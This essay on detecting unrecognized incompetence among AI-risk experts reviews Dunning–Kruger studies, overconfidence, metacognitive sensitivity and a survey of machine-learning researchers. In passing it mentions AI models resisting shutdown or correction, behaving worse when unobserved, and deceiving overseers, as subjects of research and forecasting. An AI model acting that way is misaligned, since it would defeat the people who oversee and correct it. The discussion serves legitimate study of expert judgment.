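# Detecting unrecognized incompetence in expert judgments about AI safety

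## What unrecognized incompetence is and why AI risk hides it

Governments, companies and charities ask experts how dangerous artificial intelligence may become, and the experts reply with reports, testimony and probabilities. Few readers can check these replies. Some of the experts can't check them either, because they lack the knowledge that would show them where they went wrong. Unrecognized incompetence means lacking both the skill that a judgment needs and the ability to notice that one lacks it. David Dunning, one of the two psychologists behind the Dunning–Kruger effect, described the mechanism to Scientific American in much the same terms, and added that he wished people would not use it as an insult. Unrecognized incompetence is specific to a topic or task, so even a brilliant chemist can have it when judging tax law.

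Suppose a ministry asks a panel for the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100. This is the target question, the one the ministry wants answered and whose answer nobody yet knows. One panelist says 0.1% and another says 30%. These numbers alone don't show that either panelist is incompetent.

The panelist who said 30% may have dropped a step that she would correct as soon as a colleague pointed to it. That is an ordinary error, because she has the skill to recognize it. Bad luck can also make a competent forecaster look incompetent. Someone who rightly gives twenty independent events a 5% chance each will still see at least one of them happen about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and critics will remember that one. Good luck can make guessing look like skill. If a hundred people toss coins to answer five yes-or-no questions, about three of them will get all five right. A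 dishonest panelist gives a number he knows is wrong, perhaps because his employer sells AI or his charity raises money on its dangers. He would pass a knowledge test, so the test would not reveal his dishonesty.

Reasonable disagreement is the hardest thing to tell apart from incompetence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. A panelist's distance from the panel's median is therefore poor evidence of incompetence, because the outliers may have worked through the question themselves while the people near the median copied one another.

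Panelists also can't rely on a feeling to warn them when their intuitions are wrong. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same to the person who has them. Kahneman and Klein agreed on this even though Kahneman was known for studying faulty intuitions and Klein for studying the sound intuitions of fire commanders. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure each time that he could tell how the candidate would do. The training school's figures showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling sure. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. Someone who has read ten essays that repeat a single argument, for or against AI catastrophe, has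 very consistent evidence and may feel correspondingly sure.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists can measure part of this problem as overconfidence, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) divides into three kinds. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five answers out of ten right but got three. Overplacement is overrating yourself against others, as when she thinks she came top of a class in which half the students beat her. Overprecision is giving ranges that are too narrow. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the truth (about the length of the Nile, for example), the ranges contain it less than half the time. An expert is calibrated if her stated probabilities match events, so that about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen.

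The three do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy explain why with a model in which people start from the score they expected and move only part of the way toward their impression of how the quiz went. If m is the score a person expected, y her impression of her score afterwards and α a weight between 0 and 1, her estimate of her own score is

αm + (1 − α)y.

She knows even less about other people, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to m. Say she expected 5 out of 10 (m = 5), but the quiz was hard and everyone, including her, scored 2. If she has an accurate impression of her own result and gives m an illustrative weight of 0.4 for herself and 0.7 for others, she estimates her score at 3.2 and everyone else's at 4.1. She overestimates her score but believes she did worse than the rest. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 8, she guesses 6.8 for herself and 5.9 for the others,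 so she underestimates her score but believes she did better than the rest.

Questions about AI catastrophe are extremely hard. If Moore and Healy's model applies to them, an expert may sincerely say that others know more than he does and still think his own answer is much better than it is, so his modesty about his rank is weak reassurance. Overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's answer is accurate, matters most to someone relying on experts' probabilities. In the research that Moore and Healy review, changing how a question is asked makes overprecision larger or smaller but does not reverse it.

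A commissioner probably can't screen out overconfident people with a general test. Li (2024) compared people's confidence on baseball forecasts, reasoning puzzles and guesses of body weight, and found that overestimation and overplacement varied from task to task. Overprecision might be more stable, depending on how the question is asked. Other psychologists do see a stable trait, but it is safer to test people on AI. A commissioner also needs to know how competent people are, which a measure of overconfidence doesn't show. A poor forecaster who says "I have no idea" is incompetent but fairly harmless, while a good forecaster can still give ranges that are too narrow.

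### Three skills under one title

An "AI safety expert" may be someone who builds AI systems, knows the arguments and experiments about their risks, or forecasts well. A person can have any one of these skills without the others. An engineer may train large models and never have read an experiment on whether models deceive the people who oversee them. A philosopher may know the arguments about whether AI will take over and never have given a probability that anyone could score. A superforecaster, someone recognised for an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, may have earned that record on elections and oil prices without knowing how a language model learns.

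Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule. Auditors, for instance, can be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Both professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the expertise stops. The halo effect makes it harder, because observers tend to assume that someone impressive in one respect is impressive in others. To counter this when judging predictions by non-experts, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) suggests reading them without the author's name or, failing that, imagining that the author is the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and seeing whether your opinion changes.

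The mixture of skills also makes AI forecasting surveys harder to interpret. In these surveys, researchers ask many people, usually AI specialists, for dates or probabilities of future developments. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an early one from 2012 and 2013. Respondents rated their own expertise from 0 to 9, averaging 5.85 for the survey's questions and 6.26 for technical work in AI, but they were not asked to rate their forecasting skill separately. The survey also asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if machines came to do most human jobs as well as a typical human. The average answer differed by group. It was 18% among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 24% among those from conferences on artificial general intelligence, 6% among members of a Greek AI association, and 8% among the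 most-cited authors in the field.

By Müller and Bostrom's own description, most of the general-intelligence group did technical work, so the gap is not clearly one between theorists and builders, even though they label the groups "theoretical" and "technical". Only 10% of the Greek members replied, so the gap may be due as much to who responded as to what they knew.

### When experts can learn to judge well

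Practice improves a skill only if the task lets people learn from it. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks that experts face. In his theory, competence depends on a task with suitable characteristics as well as on knowledge, temperament, thinking skills and good strategies. Kahneman and Klein report that he listed livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts as experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts as experts who perform poorly despite their experience.

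Kahneman and Klein reduce the difference to two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer cues that predict outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test turned positive, though at first they could not explain how. Poker is also regular enough to learn from, despite the luck involved, because good bets pay off over many hands. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, admirers and critics of experts have agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specific, identifiable conditions.

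Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Kahneman and Klein use the case to illustrate a "wicked" environment, where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Where feedback is accurate and errors have painful consequences, people seem to learn their limits as well. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, typically resist questions outside their competence.

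In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues applied a table by Shanteau to predictions about AI, by which they meant machines with human-level abilities. The table has ten pairs of opposing task features, one that favours experts and one that doesn't, such as static or changing material, repetitive or unique tasks, problems that can or cannot be broken into parts, and available or missing feedback. AI prediction had mostly unfavourable features. For predictions of a date, they found only one clearly favourable feature, which is that people expect some errors. Missing feedback worried them most, and the 95 dated predictions they had looked little better than guesses. AI has since produced plenty of events to forecast, but Sarma and colleagues still count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main gaps.

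But "AI prediction" is too broad a category for a commissioner, because the conditions differ greatly across three questions that the same expert might answer in one afternoon.

A forecaster predicting the best score that any AI model will reach next year on a benchmark, a standard test of AI abilities, can study past scores. Sarma and colleagues also see real regularities in the growth of computing power and in how performance improves with scale. Within a year she can check her prediction against the actual score, and she can do this for dozens of benchmarks and learn from her errors. But leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them, and test questions sometimes leak into the models' training data. She can make only one or two forecasts per benchmark, so what she learns has to be about benchmarks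 in general.

Learning to predict the result of a safety experiment is harder. Suppose researchers plan to test whether a model behaves worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching, and ask colleagues to guess the outcome. Feedback comes in weeks or months, and colleagues can guess at many such experiments. But the material changes with each new model, the question concerns behaviour (which the table lists as harder to judge than things), and specialists may dispute what the result means. As in the typhoid ward, the person making the prediction can also influence the outcome. If one researcher rewrites the scenario until the model misbehaves and another stops at the first result that shows no misbehaviour, both will see their predictions confirmed and may mistake this for skill.

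Forecasts of extinction this century meet almost none of the conditions. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, that will barely help to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Someone who said 1% gave survival a probability of 0.99, and someone who said 20% gave it 0.80, so survival favours the 1% forecast by a ratio of only 1.24 to 1. The closest comparison in Kahneman and Klein is long-range political forecasting, where the experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment for that rather than the experts. None of this is a reason to raise or lower the probability of extinction, because people who confidently say 0.1% and people who confidently say 60% have the same lack of practice.

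But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and an explicit argument can be better than the hunches of the person who makes it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise experts to break a problem into parts, and they expect models that do this to predict best. Experts can get feedback on some parts of the extinction question well before 2100, such as whether AI models of a certain kind resist correction in tests, or whether companies release them anyway, but someone still has to judge how the parts combine.

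### Choosing the test takes expertise too

A commissioner who cannot judge AI risk herself may also struggle to tell which experts can. A knowledge test may favour worried experts if its author draws the questions from experiments in which models misbehaved, or sceptics if he draws them from the practical limits of current systems and the history of failed predictions. She would need to know the field to notice the bias. Hiring an adviser to find a fair author raises the same problem, because she has to choose the adviser. Asking members of the profession to name the experts works for fire captains, whose colleagues have watched them put out fires, but people who worry about AI and people who do not may name different experts.

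Armstrong and colleagues see no evidence that people are good at choosing between competing experts, and they point out that rating an expert's judgment is itself subjective. They recommend relying on more objective signs, such as a good track record and a willingness to make clear, falsifiable predictions. Their history of the field shows how far credentials can mislead. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth summer project on AI, including Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky, were about as well placed as anyone to predict how fast the work would go, and they were badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, attacked the field's optimism in 1965 and was right on many points.

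Still, some checks require much less skill to run. Anyone can see that a panelist contradicts himself by giving an AI catastrophe a 10% chance by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100. The actual result settles a forecast of next year's benchmark score no matter who wrote the question, although someone had to decide that the question was worth asking. A review of someone's arguments is limited by the reviewer's own competence.

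Someone commissioning a judgment can therefore start with the checks that are cheap and need little knowledge of AI. Every panelist should go through all of them, because if only the people with startling numbers face scrutiny, only they can fail. A workable order is:

1. Write down which of the three skills each part of the target question needs, and have the panelists rate themselves on each. Keep the ratings to compare with later scores, and do not select people by them.
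2. Ask for the target probabilities in several forms and look for contradictions. In the same sitting, collect meta-predictions, which are forecasts of what the other panelists will answer, before anyone has seen the others' answers.
3. Look up what each panelist has predicted in public, with dates, and what happened.
4. Give a knowledge test with questions from authors on both sides of the dispute.
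5. Set seed questions, which come from the panelists' own field and whose answers the organisers know or soon will, and score the probabilities that the panelists give.
6. Send the panelists' reasoning to outside reviewers, along with the disagreements and weak spots that the cheaper checks have turned up.

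## What experts' ratings of their own competence show

Asking a panelist how well she knows a subject takes a minute and requires no knowledge of AI, but a panelist who lacks knowledge may also be unable to notice that she lacks it. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that this happens in many fields because the skill needed to do a task is often the same skill needed to judge whether it went well. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar writes ungrammatical sentences and can't see what is wrong with them. Kruger and Dunning said that poor performers carry a "dual burden" because they make mistakes and lack the metacognition, or ability to judge their own thinking, to notice them. In support of this, they found that the people with the least skill overestimated themselves the most, a pattern now called the Dunning–Kruger effect.

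### The original experiments

Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first, they asked 65 students to rate how funny 30 jokes were and compared the ratings with those of professional comedians. The students whose ratings agreed least with the comedians' were at the 12th percentile on average, but they put their own ability to recognize what is funny at the 58th.

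The other studies used questions with definite right answers. After each test, the students guessed how their score ranked among their classmates' scores.

| Test | Students | Lowest quarter: actual percentile | Lowest quarter: guess | Highest quarter: actual percentile | Highest quarter: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
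| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

Across the studies, participants in the lowest quarter scored at about the 12th percentile but estimated that they were at about the 62nd. On the 20 logic questions, they thought they had answered an average of 14.2 correctly, but they had answered 9.6.

A few weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited the best and worst scorers back to grade five other students' tests. The worst scorers' grades correlated with the true scores at 0.37, against 0.66 for the best scorers (1 would be perfect agreement). Everyone then looked at their own test again and re-estimated their rank. The best scorers raised their estimates, since they could now see that others had done worse. The worst scorers did not lower theirs, even though they had just read better answers than their own. Only 36 people took part, but the result suggests that a panel discussion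 may not show weak panelists that they are less competent than the others.

The training study was the most direct test of the dual burden. After the card puzzles, half of the 140 students spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught the relevant logic, while the other half did an unrelated task. All of them then marked which of their own answers they thought were right. In the lowest-scoring quarter, trained students correctly judged an average of 9.3 of their 10 answers, compared with 3.5 for untrained students. Learning how to solve the puzzles showed the trained students that they had failed to solve them, and they cut their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, close to the truth, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

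### The statistical objection

Most of the pattern in the table could appear even if people did not differ in self-knowledge, for example, if everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, whatever their skill.

| Quarter of the group | Average true percentile | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

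People in the lowest quarter overestimate themselves by 52.5 points and those in the highest underestimate themselves by 22.5, but everyone here is equally self-aware. They all made the same uninformed guess, which was further from the truth for the lowest quarter.

Kruger and Dunning accepted that low scorers were bound to overestimate to some degree, but argued that a purely statistical effect would make the errors at the top and bottom equally large, and the errors at the bottom were much larger. Their argument works if people's guesses cluster around the 50th percentile. But people tend to rate themselves above average, and guesses clustered around the 65th percentile are enough to make the errors larger at the bottom. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues call this the noise-plus-bias account in *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) and credit it to a 2006 paper by Burson, Larrick and Klayman.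 The noise is people's uncertainty about how they did, which pulls their guesses toward some default, and the bias is that the default is usually flattering.

Luck on the test adds to the problem. Suppose two students would each get 10 of 20 questions right on an average day, and both guess that they got 10. If one has a bad day and scores 7 while the other has a good day and scores 13, a researcher who sorts them by score will count the first as a low scorer who overestimated by 3 and the second as a high scorer who underestimated by 3. This is regression to the mean. Extreme scores are partly luck, so other measures of the same people tend to be less extreme. Researchers can remove this artefact by using one set of questions to sort people and another to measure their errors. According to McIntosh and colleagues, the effect shrinks when researchers take such steps. Ehrlinger et al. (2008),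 a follow-up that Kruger and Dunning co-wrote, corrected for measurement error and still favoured the original explanation.

### Hard tasks can make the best people look unaware

The default guess also depends on how hard the task seems. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard–easy effect. Someone who is 75% sure of every answer will look overconfident on a quiz where he gets 60% right and underconfident on one where he gets 90% right. The direction reverses when people rank themselves against others. They tend to rank themselves too low on hard tasks and too high on easy ones, as Moore and Healy's model in the previous section predicts, because they tend to forget that everyone else finds the same tasks hard or easy too.

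Burson, Larrick and Klayman used perceived difficulty to explain the Dunning–Kruger pattern. If a test feels so hard that everyone guesses they rank at the 35th percentile, the lowest quarter overestimates by an average of 22.5 points and the highest quarter underestimates by 52.5, so the best performers look the most mistaken about themselves. McIntosh and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they asked people to estimate their scores instead of their ranks. On a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfection), the average estimate was 62 and the average score was 77.5, and the best performers underestimated by more than the worst overestimated.

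Nearly everyone who has tried to forecast AI catastrophe finds it hard, but a competent panelist may assume that her colleagues find it easier and so rank herself too low. A commissioner who picks panelists by how highly they rank themselves may therefore miss some of the best.

### Are low scorers worse at knowing when they are wrong?

Noise and bias alone could produce Kruger and Dunning's famous chart, so it doesn't prove that low scorers know less about their own ability, though they might. If they do, their guesses about their scores should be more scattered than other people's, and the line relating guesses to scores should bend. Noise and bias alone would not produce these signs. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for them in a sample of the general public and found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had reported.

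Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 3,500 people in each, enough to see the shape of that line. They compared two mathematical models. In both, a person starts with a belief about her ability and revises it according to how many answers she thinks she got right. She is sometimes mistaken about an answer, with probability ε. One model gives everyone the same ε. The other lets it fall as people do better:

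ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly).

The second model, which includes Kruger and Dunning's claim, fitted better on both tests. For logic, the best fit was ε₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.15. With these values, someone with 5 of 20 answers right would misjudge about 46% of their answers, and someone with 15 right would misjudge about 39%. The difference is probably real but small, and by these figures high scorers also misjudged many of their answers. Letting ε, the chance of misjudging an answer, vary reduced the squared prediction error by only 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic, which may be why the difference was hard to detect in smaller studies. Jansen and colleagues had to infer ε from one overall estimate per person, because they did not ask about each answer.

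McIntosh and colleagues measured the skill of 151 students and graduates with 48 pattern puzzles, then gave them 90 more and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared even after the researchers removed the artefact caused by lucky and unlucky scores. Weaker solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they were also less confident than strong solvers. Their average confidence matched that of strong solvers on the puzzles the strong solvers got wrong. The researchers estimated that differences in score accounted for the pattern, and that differences in metacognition slightly weakened it.

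They conclude that their data refute the dual-burden account. That seems too strong, because they tested only one type of puzzle, with two possible answers, and a weak solver can easily tell when he is guessing on it. It also conflicts with how Jansen and colleagues interpret their own, much larger samples. Both teams agree that people who do badly are worse at telling which of their answers are right, but they disagree about whether this causes the overestimation. A commissioner can leave that question open. There is much less support for the idea that incompetent people are more confident than experts. Even in Kruger and Dunning's table, the lowest quarter ranked themselves below the highest quarter's self-ranking, though still much too high.

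### Following the wrong rule

McIntosh and colleagues allow that, as an exception, someone who follows a mistaken rule may give wrong answers with high confidence. Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles may be an example. Each puzzle showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and gave a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other." Students had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. The tempting choice of A and 7 is wrong because nothing behind the 7 could break it. A student who always picks the cards that match the rule will find every puzzle easy and get every one wrong. The lowest-scoring quarter of students averaged 0.3 right out of 10 and thought they had 5.5, which looks more like the result of a wrong method than of guessing. A wrong method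 may also explain why ten minutes of teaching helped so much.

Kruger and Dunning add that people need some minimal idea of how to answer before they can overestimate themselves. Most people know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs, but nearly everyone has some idea of how to answer questions about AI risk. One panelist may believe that programmers write a language model's behaviour line by line, so that they can find and delete any dangerous tendency. Another may believe that a model which deceived someone in a staged test must be deceiving its users all the time. Either belief lets a panelist answer dozens of questions quickly and consistently, and neither panelist would feel that he was guessing. The first would probably underrate the danger and the second overrate it, and both might truthfully report that they feel well informed.

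### Measuring metacognitive sensitivity

A commissioner can learn more by asking experts how confident they are in each answer than by asking them for one overall rating of their competence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. Organisers can measure it by giving panelists questions with known answers and having them mark each of their answers as confident or unconfident.

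| Panelist and marking | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, confident | 10 | 2 |
| Ana, unconfident | 2 | 6 |
| Ben, confident | 7 | 5 |
| Ben, unconfident | 5 | 3 |

Ana and Ben each got 12 questions right, and each was confident about 12 answers. If each says "I think I got 12 right", both self-ratings are exactly right. But Ana was confident about 83% of her right answers and only 25% of her wrong ones, while Ben was confident about 58% of his right answers and 63% of his wrong ones. A reader can therefore rely more on Ana's answers when she is confident, but can learn almost nothing from Ben's confidence about whether he is right.

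The usual summary is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one of a person's right answers and one of her wrong answers at random. The AUC is the chance that she was more confident in the right one, counting ties as half. When there are only two levels of confidence, it equals

AUC = ½ × (1 + H − F),

where H is the share of right answers she was confident about and F is the share of wrong ones. Ana's AUC is ½ × (1 + 0.83 − 0.25) = 0.79. Ben's is ½ × (1 + 0.58 − 0.63) = 0.48, about what someone would get by assigning confidence with a coin toss (0.5). If panelists rate their confidence from 0 to 100 instead, the definition is the same.

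The AUC needs a fair number of questions. McIntosh and colleagues used 90, but *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance with 704 participants, had only six in its final test. The researchers could calculate an AUC for only about 400 people, because the rest had either no wrong answers or no right ones. The average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the groups with and without AI help, but individual values varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.3. Twenty questions are better than six, but chance could still explain part of the gap between Ana and Ben.

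Metacognitive sensitivity also depends on skill, since someone who knows little about a subject has little to base her confidence on. McIntosh and colleagues therefore calculated metacognitive efficiency as well, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. d′ measures how well a person's answers distinguish the right option from the wrong one, and meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce her confidence ratings if she had perfect insight into the evidence behind her answers. Someone with a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 0.9 has an efficiency of 0.6. In their data, weak solvers had lower sensitivity, but their efficiency was no worse than anyone else's. Efficiency matters to psychologists who want to know how well people use the information they have, but sensitivity is enough for a commissioner, who mostly wants to know whether a panelist's confidence is a useful guide to her accuracy.

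A panelist can have high sensitivity and still be overconfident. If she is 99% sure of every right answer and 95% sure of every wrong one, she has a perfect AUC of 1, but someone who acts on her 95% answers will be wrong every time. To catch this, the commissioner has to score the probabilities themselves, for instance with the Brier score.

### People who work with AI

Many AI researchers now use AI models in their work, which may affect how well they judge that work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans the 20 logic problems that Jansen and colleagues had used, and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. Jansen and colleagues' unaided participants had averaged 9.5, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. More than half of the ChatGPT users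 said they relied on the model heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

Respondents' confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were right. It averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 respondents, confidence did no better than chance.

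People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, a finding that attracted attention. But the correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and applying it in practice, had even weaker correlations with overestimation, which could easily be due to chance. AI literacy was also unrelated to the AUC.

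Participants rated their own understanding of AI on the questionnaire, which they filled in after the logic problems. People who generally think well of themselves would report both a good understanding of AI and a high score, and this could produce the correlation even if real knowledge of AI had no effect. The study therefore shows that people who say they understand AI also tend to overestimate how well they did with its help. A study would need to test what people know about AI to find out whether that knowledge causes the overestimation.

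It is also unclear whether AI help made people overestimate more. In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised payment for accurate estimates and recruited their own comparison group, who solved the problems without AI. The group with AI overestimated by 3.8 points and the group without it by 3.9. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people underestimated their final scores on average, with or without AI help. Whether people overestimate also depends on how strong the model is. Fernandes and colleagues used a May 2024 version of ChatGPT. With a model that solved all 20 problems, people who copied its answers and still guessed 16.5 would underestimate their scores.

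Fernandes and colleagues recruited members of the public, used a questionnaire designed for non-experts and set logic problems unrelated to AI risk, so none of this is evidence that AI researchers are unusually bad at judging their own competence. The results still give a commissioner reason not to treat a panelist's claim to understand how these systems work, or to be familiar with safety concepts, as evidence of good judgment. They also suggest that if a panelist used a model to prepare his analysis, his confidence in the analysis may partly reflect how convincing the model's answers sounded. The commissioner can ask him which steps he checked himself, and how.

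### Reading a panelist's self-rating

A high self-rating is weak evidence of competence. In McIntosh and colleagues' study, people's estimates of their rank correlated with their performance at 0.43. If both follow bell curves, the person who ranks himself higher in a randomly chosen pair is the better performer with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. For r = 0.43 this is about 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A commissioner should expect less than that from a panel. These people had just finished 90 puzzles of the kind they were rating themselves on, while nobody has practised forecasting extinction. Panelists are also more alike in skill than a random group, which makes them harder to rank. In *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, trainee surgeons in São Paulo rated themselves after some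 of their first keyhole gallbladder operations. The best and worst quarters differed clearly in performance, but their self-ratings did not.

Asking people how they did on a specific test is more informative than asking them to rate their general ability. The students who took Kruger and Dunning's grammar test rated their general ability in grammar and also estimated how many questions they had got right. The general rating correlated with their scores at only 0.14, and the estimate at 0.54. At those correlations, choosing the better of two students by their general ratings would be right about 54% of the time, and by their estimates about 68%. So instead of asking panelists whether they are experts on AI safety, a commissioner can describe a set of 20 questions on, say, how developers train language models, and ask how many they expect to get right. She should ask again after they have answered.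 If a panelist expected 16, got 8 and still thinks he got 16, she learns that he didn't recognize his mistakes even after taking the test, which a rating of his general expertise could not show.

Low self-ratings can be more useful than high ones. Experts gain little by admitting ignorance, so when a panelist says she knows nothing about how companies test their models, the commissioner can probably believe her and give that part of the work to someone else. Discounting her other answers as well would be a mistake, because she may be excellent at forecasting and has shown that she knows one of her limits.

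A commissioner can't diagnose the Dunning–Kruger effect in a single panelist, because the effect is a pattern in group averages. Someone who puts himself at the 70th percentile could belong to any quarter of the group. A panelist who confidently forecasts catastrophe or safety could know a great deal or very little, although people on both sides of the dispute over AI risk may be tempted to attribute their opponents' confidence to the effect. The commissioner has to test panelists to find out how much they know.

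## Testing what experts know about AI safety

The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes close to such a test. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) answered. They rated how well they knew eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

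| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals | 63% |
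| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
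| Markov random fields | Models of many variables as a network in which each depends directly only on its neighbours | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is the least obvious of these. An AI built only to prove theorems might resist being switched off, because it can't prove theorems once it is off. An example of scalable oversight is using one AI model to point out flaws in another's work, so that a person can judge work she couldn't check alone.

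Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence. According to the results, however, 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term. Quoting the abstract therefore makes AI experts seem less familiar with the concept than they said they were.

### Does ignorance explain low concern?

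Respondents who knew less about AI safety also tended to worry less. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

That may be true of some people, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Only about a quarter of respondents knew scalable oversight that well, so the 15% is three or four people. The safety researchers also pull the figure down. They were 9.3% of the sample, which is about ten people out of 111, or eight if the total was 86, which fits the percentages for the different jobs better. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, and their average answer was so low that none of them can have agreed about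 the off switch. If they all knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would raise the 15% to between 20% and 26%. A gap would remain, but it would depend on fewer than twenty people.

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). By the formula in the previous section, in a random pair of respondents, the one who knew the term better would be less dismissive of these risks about 57% of the time. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40.

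Even a strong correlation between knowledge of AI safety and concern about AI would not show that the knowledge causes the concern. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks, so their concern may have led to their knowledge. A fellowship in AI safety probably attracts worried people and then teaches them its vocabulary. Field also relied on respondents' ratings of their own knowledge, without checking them.

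Respondents can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half (51%) expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though most of them knew little or nothing about the term. 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, but many of them probably do it whenever they train a model.

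Field also ran a small experiment that bears on why some respondents were unconcerned. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Beliefs hardly changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. If people were unconcerned mainly because they had never encountered the arguments, Russell's summary should have had some effect. But five minutes of reading may be too little to change beliefs, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey. Field takes the result as a sign of settled worldviews, which doesn't fit well with the idea that sceptics just haven't read enough.

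The safety researchers were less familiar than other respondents with some machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. The survey does not support the conclusion that the engineers were calm because they knew too little about AI safety. The same reasoning would imply that the safety researchers were alarmed because they knew too little about machine learning, which the survey does not support either.

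### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the title phrase for when experts pass judgment in a field where they lack expertise. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne says an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Pauling had both in chemistry but not in medicine.

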